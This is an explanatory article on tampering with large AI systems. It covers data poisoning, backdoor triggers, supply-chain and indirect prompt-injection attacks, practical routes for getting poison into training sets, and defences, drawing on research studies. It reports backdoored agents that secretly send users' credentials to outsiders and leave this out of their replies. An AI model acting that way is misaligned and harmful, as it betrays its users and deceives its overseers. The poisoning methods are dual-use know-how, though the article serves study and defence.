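# Illegal interference with large connected AI systems: how tampering works and the legal and technical safeguards against it

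## How connectivity, bulk data and constant updating expose an AI system

Interference with an AI system means deliberately altering its data, behaviour or availability without the right to do so. A person can interfere with a chatbot by planting false examples in the material it learns from, inserting malicious code into a program it depends on, or sending it so many requests that nobody else can get an answer. Large AI systems offer more places to attempt sabotage than earlier computer systems did, because they learn from text that strangers wrote, read mail and web pages while they work, and keep changing after their release.

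### Models, weights, agents and updates

The core of an AI system is its model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each of its small processing units acts on the next. A program sets the weights through training. It feeds the model an example, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, the first round of training (pre-training) takes a leading model through billions or trillions of examples. It runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples,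 such as radiology images, to fit it to a particular job.

To turn a model into a product, developers combine it with other software, data sources and tools, which together make up an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text, such as sending an email that a chatbot would only draft. Its software prompts the model for a next step, uses a tool to carry it out, returns the result to the model and repeats the process.

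The company behind an AI system may update it by installing new versions of the surrounding code, fine-tuning the weights on new examples, replacing the model, or refreshing the documents it retrieves information from. The company can rarely avoid updates altogether. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that models may degrade over time and then need retraining on current data, in addition to the usual bug fixes.

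### Interference and theft

Security specialists usually sort attacks by which of three properties they damage: confidentiality (outsiders cannot see the data), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (authorised people can use it when they need to). *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, EU training material for data protection officers, sets out this division.

The standard definitions for AI come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses the words "deliberate interference" for two kinds of attack. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity attack forces the system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* distinguishes both from privacy compromise,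 which is the leaking of training data, weights or other restricted information. Copying a company's weights harms the company but does not change how the system works, so such theft is a different subject.

The border is not perfectly clean. An attacker may change how an email assistant behaves precisely so that it forwards private mail, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as a blend of the two. The change in behaviour is still interference, whatever the attacker does with the mail. (What a court would call interference is a further question, and belongs to the criminal law.)

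### The European Commission's diagnosis

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2020) 64), published on 19 February 2020, examines whether product law could cope with AI, robots and the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with a network connection. It lists features that make such products hard to regulate, including connectivity, dependence on data and openness to updates after sale. It adds that connectivity and openness can expose the products to cyber-threats.

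Connectivity, bulk data and constant updating each let something from outside into the system, through a network connection, a data supply or an update channel. Autonomy, opacity and complexity, which are also on the list, can make the resulting damage worse or harder to trace, but they do not let anything in.

The Commission's examples of hostile access involved connectivity. Iceland reported a children's smartwatch so poorly secured that a stranger could use it to track or contact the child. Germany reported a car radio with software gaps that might let an outsider reach the vehicle's control systems. The Commission's data examples were accidents in which a detector fails in poor light or a fruit-picking robot injures someone because of gaps in its dataset. Its main concern about updates was that a large enough software change might legally turn the product into a new one that needs a fresh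 safety assessment.

Security researchers have since considered data that somebody has made faulty on purpose. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, finds that large data pipelines, centralised model ecosystems and opaque dependencies on third parties widen the routes for covert compromise. These factors are similar to those on the 2020 list, but the review considers how an attacker could exploit them.

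### A hospital's triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. The vendor puts the product together in a typical way.

The vendor starts from a model that another company pre-trained on text from the web, because very few organisations can afford to pre-train their own. Anyone able to publish a web page, or edit a public one, may therefore have contributed to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues write that in most cases no single entity controls all of the data behind such a model. Large datasets are often lists of links to other people's servers, and the owner of a server can change what a link leads to.

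Next the vendor fine-tunes the model on the hospital's old triage records. An intruder in the records system could relabel some of them. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar fictional case, in which a hacker adds mislabelled exams to a hospital's databases and the diagnosis software then clears patients who are ill. Placing malicious examples in training data is called data poisoning. A subtler attacker can use such examples to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. If the trigger is an odd phrase in a patient's notes, the assistant will do well in every test that lacks the phrase.

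The vendor downloaded the base model as a file from a public site. Whoever uploaded it could have put a backdoor in the weights, or added code that runs as soon as a computer loads the file. The surrounding software also comes from strangers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects of the sort that companies combine into an AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, for a total of 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A supply-chain attack compromises a component that the victim installs or updates from someone else.

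Once the assistant is in daily use, it fetches the hospital's guidelines, the referral letter and perhaps a drug maker's web page for each patient, and the software adds all of this to the model's input. If the letter contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model can follow it as if the user had given it. Hiding instructions in material that a system reads is called indirect prompt injection. Nurses also mark each suggestion right or wrong, and the vendor fine-tunes the model on their marks every few months, so anyone with an account, including a stolen one, can slightly influence what the next version learns.

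These points and the ordinary input box make up most of the assistant's attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can insert data, instructions or code.

| Entry point | Property behind it | What an attacker can change | How the vendor can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data dependence | The weights | Retrain, or try to remove the fault |
| Shared model files | Updating | The weights, or the computer that loads the file | Replace the file, if a clean one exists |
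| Software libraries | Updating | The code around the model | Install a clean version and replace exposed passwords |
| Documents read at run time | Connectivity | Individual answers or actions | Remove the document and reverse the actions, where possible |
| User feedback | Data dependence and updating | The weights, at the next fine-tuning | Return to earlier weights |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. A model file is listed under updating because the vendor gets it from someone else and will probably get the next version the same way. It could also go under data dependence, since whoever made the file chose the model's training data. Feedback falls under two properties because a false mark has no effect until the vendor trains on it.

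Attackers can also combine methods. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a realistic adversary who begins as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for a system to retrieve it, and uses the resulting behaviour to gain more access. The survey also warns that "poisoning" is too vague a term unless it specifies what is poisoned, which might be training data, retrieved documents, an agent's stored memory or the description of a tool. This matters in practice because a filter on the training data does not check documents that arrive later, such as a new referral letter.

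### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker uses only the model's ordinary input channel, submitting an input crafted to make the finished model err. Vassilev and colleagues cite a well-known case in which small alterations to images of stop signs led vision models to classify them as speed limit signs. People often don't notice such changes. The attack doesn't alter the model, so there is nothing in the system to clean up, and the next unaltered stop sign gets the right label. A backdoor, by contrast, typically requires the attacker to corrupt the training and later supply an input containing the trigger. Evasive inputs are hard to screen out, because theoretical work has shown that detecting them is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, which remains a hard problem.

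### What changes with scale

Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February. Most of them rely on shared models. Most developers start from a base model trained by one of a small number of organisations, so a backdoor in that model can pass into a triage assistant and many unrelated products. Shared software also concentrates the risk. A gateway program gives an application one connection to many companies' models, and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that a compromised gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request.

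Customers may also be unable to return to a safe version. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users had no older version to select. No attack caused this drop, but an attacker who gained control of a provider's release process would reach just as many customers, who would be just as unable to go back.

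Central control also has a benefit, because repairs spread as quickly as faults. The European Commission gives the example of a phone maker that, during a 2017 recall, used an update to cut the dangerous phones' battery capacity to zero so that people would stop using them.

Training datasets are often too large to inspect by hand. LAION-5B, a collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and many of its descendants, holds five billion samples. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, which any responsible developer would want to keep out. A person who looked at one sample a second, day and night, would need about 158 years to get through the set. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, which are best at catching the kinds of bad material somebody thought to look for. A poisoned example may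 look like an ordinary sentence, and the 250-document experiment suggests that an attacker needs few of them.

AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can find the faulty line, rewrite it and ship the correction. A model's weights contain no such line, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do. Repeating the training does not settle the question either. Small variations in how the chips order and round their arithmetic add up, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. A digital fingerprint of the file can show that nobody has swapped it since release but, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, it reveals nothing about what happened during training.

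The clean remedy is to discard the poisoned examples and retrain the model from scratch, but the developer must be able to identify those examples and pay for the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. "Unlearning" methods aim to remove the effects of the bad data without full retraining. Exact unlearning requires the repaired model to be statistically indistinguishable from one never trained on the bad data, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls computationally infeasible for large language models (models that work with text). Approximate unlearning allows a bounded difference, but traces of the data may survive in the weights, where a carefully built prompt can bring them out.

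Still, some backdoors can be removed. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, take the average difference as the "direction" of the backdoor, and edit the weights so that the affected layers can no longer add activity in that direction. The basic version of this edit also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse. A refined version holds four refusal directions fixed and reduced the success rate of code-injection backdoors to 0%. The method requires the defender to know the trigger already.

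A second method does not require that knowledge. The defender installs a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, which tends to displace the unknown one, and then trains the harmless one away. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When up to four backdoors were installed in the same model, the first step erased only about 36%, although removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 installed alongside it. Unlike the researchers, the hospital's vendor would not know which triggers to test afterwards, so it would have no direct way to tell whether the method had worked on its assistant.

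## The 250-document experiment: how little poisoned data it takes

Before 2025, researchers studying the poisoning of pre-training data usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text, and even a thousandth of a very large collection is more than most attackers could write. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which contradicts that assumption. They used 250 documents to plant a working backdoor in models of every size they tried, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

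### Seventy-two models and one trigger

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found made the best use of a fixed computing budget. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model handles as one unit. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data, to separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

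Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public-domain text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this fairly harmless availability attack because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after the model has been trained to refuse them.

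To test the attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 opening passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

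The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. Dividing by the 260 billion tokens that the largest model read gives 0.0000016, which is 0.00016%. Had the attacker needed 1% of that dataset, the bill would have been 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.55 million documents, some 6,200 times as many. The same arithmetic for all four sizes, at the standard amount of data, looks like this:

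| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 238,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548,000 |

One person could produce 250 documents. Getting them into a training set, and past its filters, is a separate problem.

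### Other behaviours, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is simple to learn, so the first result might have been a special case. Souly and colleagues therefore continued training a half-trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, on documents that switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on. Packing many of them into one batch (the group of examples a program processes before each adjustment of the weights) made them less effective. The researchers guess that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data.

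Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, mattered more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

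The title says "near-constant" because in fine-tuning the number of poisoned examples needed rises slightly as the dataset grows. On a curve that the researchers fitted to the Llama results, the number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers warn that other curves could fit about as well. If the pattern holds for triage records, an intruder who can alter a hundred of them is about as dangerous to a hospital with 100,000 records as to one with 1,000.

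### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

A backdoor makes a model respond in a particular way to a trigger that clean data rarely contains. Ordinary documents don't show what should follow "SUDO" in angle brackets, so training on more of them does little to weaken the backdoor. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any weakening the extra clean text causes.

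General damage to a model's writing is another matter, because every clean document bears on it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, published in September, study how this damage grows with the poisoned share of the data, ε. They measure it as Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text compared with an otherwise identical model trained without poison. In their own training runs the relation is roughly

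Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C is a constant and the exponent a is usually not a whole number. The exponent determines how much dilution helps. If a is 2, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000. If a is 0.5, it cuts the damage by only 10.

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth training objective with a well-defined optimum generally gives a = 2, so a fractional exponent needs another cause. They propose heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. Capping the influence of extreme examples loses some of this signal, but raising the cap gives the poison more influence. The best cap depends on ε, and this dependence makes the exponent fractional.

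They then solve a simplified model exactly. A number q describes the tail, with a smaller q meaning more extreme examples. The exponent turns out to depend on how much data there is for each feature the model has to learn:

- If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, each feature gets only a few clean examples. A single poisoned one can overwhelm them, and the damage shrinks as ε^(q/(q+2)).
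- If data is so plentiful that every feature has a large number of clean examples, these outweigh the poison, and the damage shrinks as ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so dilution helps much less when data is scarce. Below a q of about 1.24, the order reverses. For real language models, Halder and colleagues suggest that the cap comes from limited training time, which gives a = 2β/(β+γ). Here β is the rate at which the remaining error on clean data shrinks during training, and γ is the rate at which the poison's influence builds up. This last step depends on modelling assumptions that they leave open, and in their runs the exponent changes with training time and model size.

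If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the dataset grows, as in the 250-document experiment, the poisoned share ε falls towards zero and, for any positive exponent, so does the damage. That agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that backdoored models wrote coherently without the trigger, and that a poisoned Pythia model scored about as well on standard tests as the original. It does not explain why the trigger worked equally well at poisoned shares of 0.0035% and 0.00016%, since any positive exponent would make it weaker at the lower share. The two results are compatible because Halder and colleagues measured writing quality on clean text, at much higher poison rates, and did not test a backdoor. The theory applies to the backdoor at most by analogy, with the trigger being like a feature that has almost no clean examples to outweigh the poison.

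Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, address the question more directly because they analyse the backdoor itself. They calculate how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must shift an input from normal ones, as the poisoned share π shrinks. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If the model learns its features, as modern networks do, it grows only as π^(−1/4). Between the smallest and largest models in the table above, the poisoned share falls by a factor of about 22. The trigger would then have to be nearly five times stronger with fixed features, but only about twice as strong with learned ones. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and it worked equally well at every model size, so feature learning brings the theory closer to the experiment but does not fully explain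 the result. The formulas also come from a model with a single artificial neuron, though small image classifiers showed the same advantage for attackers.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some cases clean data helps the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model fine-tuned on the output of another copy of itself can pick up that copy's habits even from unrelated material. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still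 produced no German.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together. The model ties the German habit to the task of continuing a list of numbers, which never comes up in normal conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, and this leaves the name as the thing that goes with German. A simple statistical model captures the idea. If p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones, the share of the habit that appears when the trigger does is

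L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(b + s·n))

where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants b and c express how strongly training resists tying the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values b = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists give L of about 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean lists. As n grows without limit, L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends on the count of poisoned examples and not at all on their share. This is the most direct account available of why a count might decide the matter, although it describes fine-tuning on data of one kind and nobody has tested it in pre-training.

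The effect also occurs outside German and number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading, under a prompt to cheat in that way. When all the training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned (harmful or hostile, for instance). The share rose to 15.7% when four fifths of the examples were clean. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the error rate on digits with a trigger patch rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

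These findings have limits. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the habit. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned it from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data brought the German answers back to 0%. Most of the experiments used two small language models. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which the poisoned share did seem to matter. In that study, poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference ratings in a training set failed to plant a general-purpose backdoor.

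This is a problem for anyone who screens data in pieces. The hospital's vendor might fine-tune a test model on a suspicious set of triage records alone, see nothing odd, and put them back among thousands of clean records in the same format. Mixing them with the clean records could be what makes the backdoor work.

### From gibberish to actions

Souly and colleagues had not tested whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into a product, and they did not know whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used clean further training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by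 typing commands into a computer. This training consisted of fine-tuning on worked examples, training towards answers that people preferred, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing tasks.

The backdoor survived, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts that contained the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures make the attack look somewhat more reliable than it is, because a prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

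The trigger in those tests was any folder path containing a particular company's name. Staff at that company might type such a path every day, so the attacker would not need to plant anything once the agent is in use. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose did far better than imitation conversations (92.7% against 3.2%). Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training overwrites a learned way of responding more easily than something the model has learned as fact.

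A poison rate of 0.1% here means about half a million short documents, far more than 250. In a single run with the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. The agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poison than it took to reliably reduce a 13-billion-parameter model to gibberish. So an action that has to survive a full training pipeline seems to need far more poison than gibberish, at least for a reliable attack. Hu and colleagues never varied the size of the dataset, so it is unknown whether such an action needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share. They also tested only one fixed command and no models above 4 billion parameters. Success rose with model size throughout, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable.

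### Triggers that are not in the data

In the experiments so far, a developer who guessed the trigger could search the training data for it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in the data. They worked out how training on the secret pair would change a model's weights, then searched for other text that would change them in nearly the same direction and mixed it into the training set. The attack worked with this text making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

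For each token of the secret response, the researchers checked whether it was among the model's 20 likeliest predictions, which happens about once in 2,500 tries for a random token. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting so many matches by chance was below 10^−55. The purpose was benign, since a dataset's owner could use such a secret to prove that somebody had trained on the data without permission. As an attack, the method has serious drawbacks. The attacker has to know how the target model splits text into tokens and needs the computing power to train a similar model first. The resulting text is close to nonsense, and an off-the-shelf quality filter flagged every poisoned sample. The secret prompts were long strings of random tokens, which no ordinary user would type by accident.

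### Clean training as a remedy

A developer who suspects poisoning can keep training on clean data, which Souly and colleagues found weakens the backdoor at varying speeds. In Pythia, the switch to German weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. In Llama, about 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. A hundred of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia.

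That last remedy targeted the specific unwanted behaviour, which a real developer would not know. Hu and colleagues used clean training with no particular target, and it barely changed their strongest backdoor. The backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The two studies also differ in model size and type of poison, so the comparison is only a loose one. It still suggests that a backdoor is easier to remove when the defender knows what to target, as with the weight-editing method of Kim, Lampos and Drayson, which works well for a defender who already has the trigger.

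### Finding a backdoor without the trigger

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor and tested four ways to detect it. They fine-tuned agents based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to do the user's work correctly, but also to send the user's credentials to an outside address once the computer's date reached 2026. Once triggered, the agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests. At standard settings, their replies never mentioned it, because the poisoned training examples paired the theft with replies that left it out.

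Across 161 training runs on the smaller model, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor took hold. It never did with fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Clean examples instead helped keep the backdoor hidden. It fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, but in only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples. Near the threshold, success was largely a matter of chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training error but success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so a developer watching the training error would not have noticed the backdoor.

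The best detector examined the agent's commands rather than the model itself. A small classifier screened every command before it ran and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judged whether the user's request justified them. Together they caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. The checks added about half a second per command on average. At that error rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would have about 17 of them wrongly stopped. Every theft in the test used the same command, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. The method also can't catch an attack that involves no suspicious command, such as a backdoor that makes the triage assistant rate a heart attack as minor.

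Anyone who has the weights can also run the model at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its choices more random. A poisoned model may then show its hidden behaviour without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents attempted the theft on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while an agent trained only on the clean examples never did in 12,000 trials. But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the theft by searching for a command they already knew, and they have not tested the method on others.

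Inspecting the weights directly is harder because all fine-tuning moves them. Pallakonda and colleagues compared each poisoned model with a clean model trained the same way on the same conversations, without the poison. On their measure, the smaller poisoned model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far from the original as its clean counterpart's, and the larger one's 1.46 times as far. The models' internal activity was a weaker clue, with a ratio of only 1.04 in the smaller model.

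Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors. On a test of truthfulness, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart, and on one safety test the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. Such tests average over ordinary prompts, which don't trigger a well-made backdoor, so a vendor that chooses its base model by benchmark scores would learn nothing about backdoors from them. The vendor could try high-temperature sampling on the downloaded model, but to compare the weights it would need the publisher's true training recipe, which a publisher who had planted a backdoor could misstate.

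## Web comments and edited pages: how poisoned text gets into training data

An attacker who has written 250 poisoned documents still has to get them into a training set. In hundreds of papers on data poisoning, researchers assumed that the attacker could do this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, and found two cheap ways. One is to change a web page after a dataset's makers have looked at it, and the other is to change it just before they copy it.

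### Expired web addresses

The first method targets image datasets that are only lists of links with captions. Publishing links saves the makers from storing hundreds of terabytes and from redistributing other people's copyrighted work. But website owners only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put any picture at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the dataset's makers and its later users see different things at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, so they have to buy domains whose captions already suit the attack.

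The researchers examined ten datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. To test a smaller attack, they trained an image model on a private copy of that dataset after replacing 1,000 pictures, all from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The model mislabeled a chosen image in 60% of attempts. Replacing a different set of 1,000 pictures caused a chosen image to be classified as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

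An old dataset is a useful target only if people still download it. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To check whether somebody had already tried the attack, they searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. The closest match belonged to a speculator who had replaced the pictures with an advertisement.

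### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second method targets Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and where volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly. AI developers download snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead of copying the live site. At the time of the study, Wikipedia's operators produced these snapshots twice a month. A malicious edit that is on the page when the snapshot program reaches it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site five minutes later. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

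An edit made too early gives volunteers time to reverse it, and one made too late misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues wrote the share of edits that succeed as

A = average over all articles of (1 − r) × m

where r is the probability that somebody reverses the edit before the snapshot, and m is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 if it comes after. With the best choice of timing, A was 0.065, so an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Across 35 other language editions the results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

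The researchers made no edits and worked only from Wikipedia's public records. They expect that bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, but the 250-document result later showed that an attacker would need far less.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models, while about 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments under other people's articles, as spammers and propagandists already do. The attacker doesn't need to buy anything or know which pages a developer will use.

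The researchers split the problem into three stages and estimated the probability of each, given that the poison has passed the one before:

P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(crawler's text keeps it) × P(filters keep it)

- **Can an outsider write on the page?** The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.
- **Does the comment reach the extracted text?** Developers use a program to turn each page into plain text, and it drops menus, buttons and sometimes comments. It kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.
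- **Does the page pass the filters?** Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier trained to recognise good text. Multiplying the three gives 5.5%.

The overall probability is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues simulated the injections by replacing the comments in stored copies of real pages with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then running the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3. They also posted comments to private installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that the comments appeared in the extracted text.

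If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n poisoned documents needs about n/p attempts. For 250 documents, that is 250 / 0.00134, or roughly 186,000 pages, which automated commenting software could handle. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The first row below is the researchers' own case, and the other rows rework their figures.

| Assumption | Chance per page | Pages to attempt |
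|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the crawl | 0.13% | 186,000 |
| Only pages with a comment section | 4.0% | 6,300 |
| Random pages, but only comment sections that need no account | 0.03% | 820,000 |
| Random pages, matching the 250 documents in total length | 0.13% | 6.2 million |

The second row is low because the attacker skips the 96.6% of pages that have nowhere to comment. The third uses a separate count, in which only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The last row accounts for length. A comment is about 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680, so it would take about 8,400 comments to supply as much text. That experiment used only long documents, so it does not show whether 250 short comments would be enough. It also used gibberish, whereas the survival rates here are for fluent English.

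All four rows leave out other obstacles. Spam filters and moderators delete comments, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see such defences from the stored pages. Their sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas a real attacker would need the crawler to come back after the comment appeared. They point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would affect that many only by commenting on every page that allows it.

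### What the poison does not survive

Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements did not work as a way to put text on other people's pages. Common Crawl's stored pages contained more than a million advertising slots, but 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of the advertisements were in sealed frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. The little text that appeared came from the advertising networks' own software, not from advertisers.

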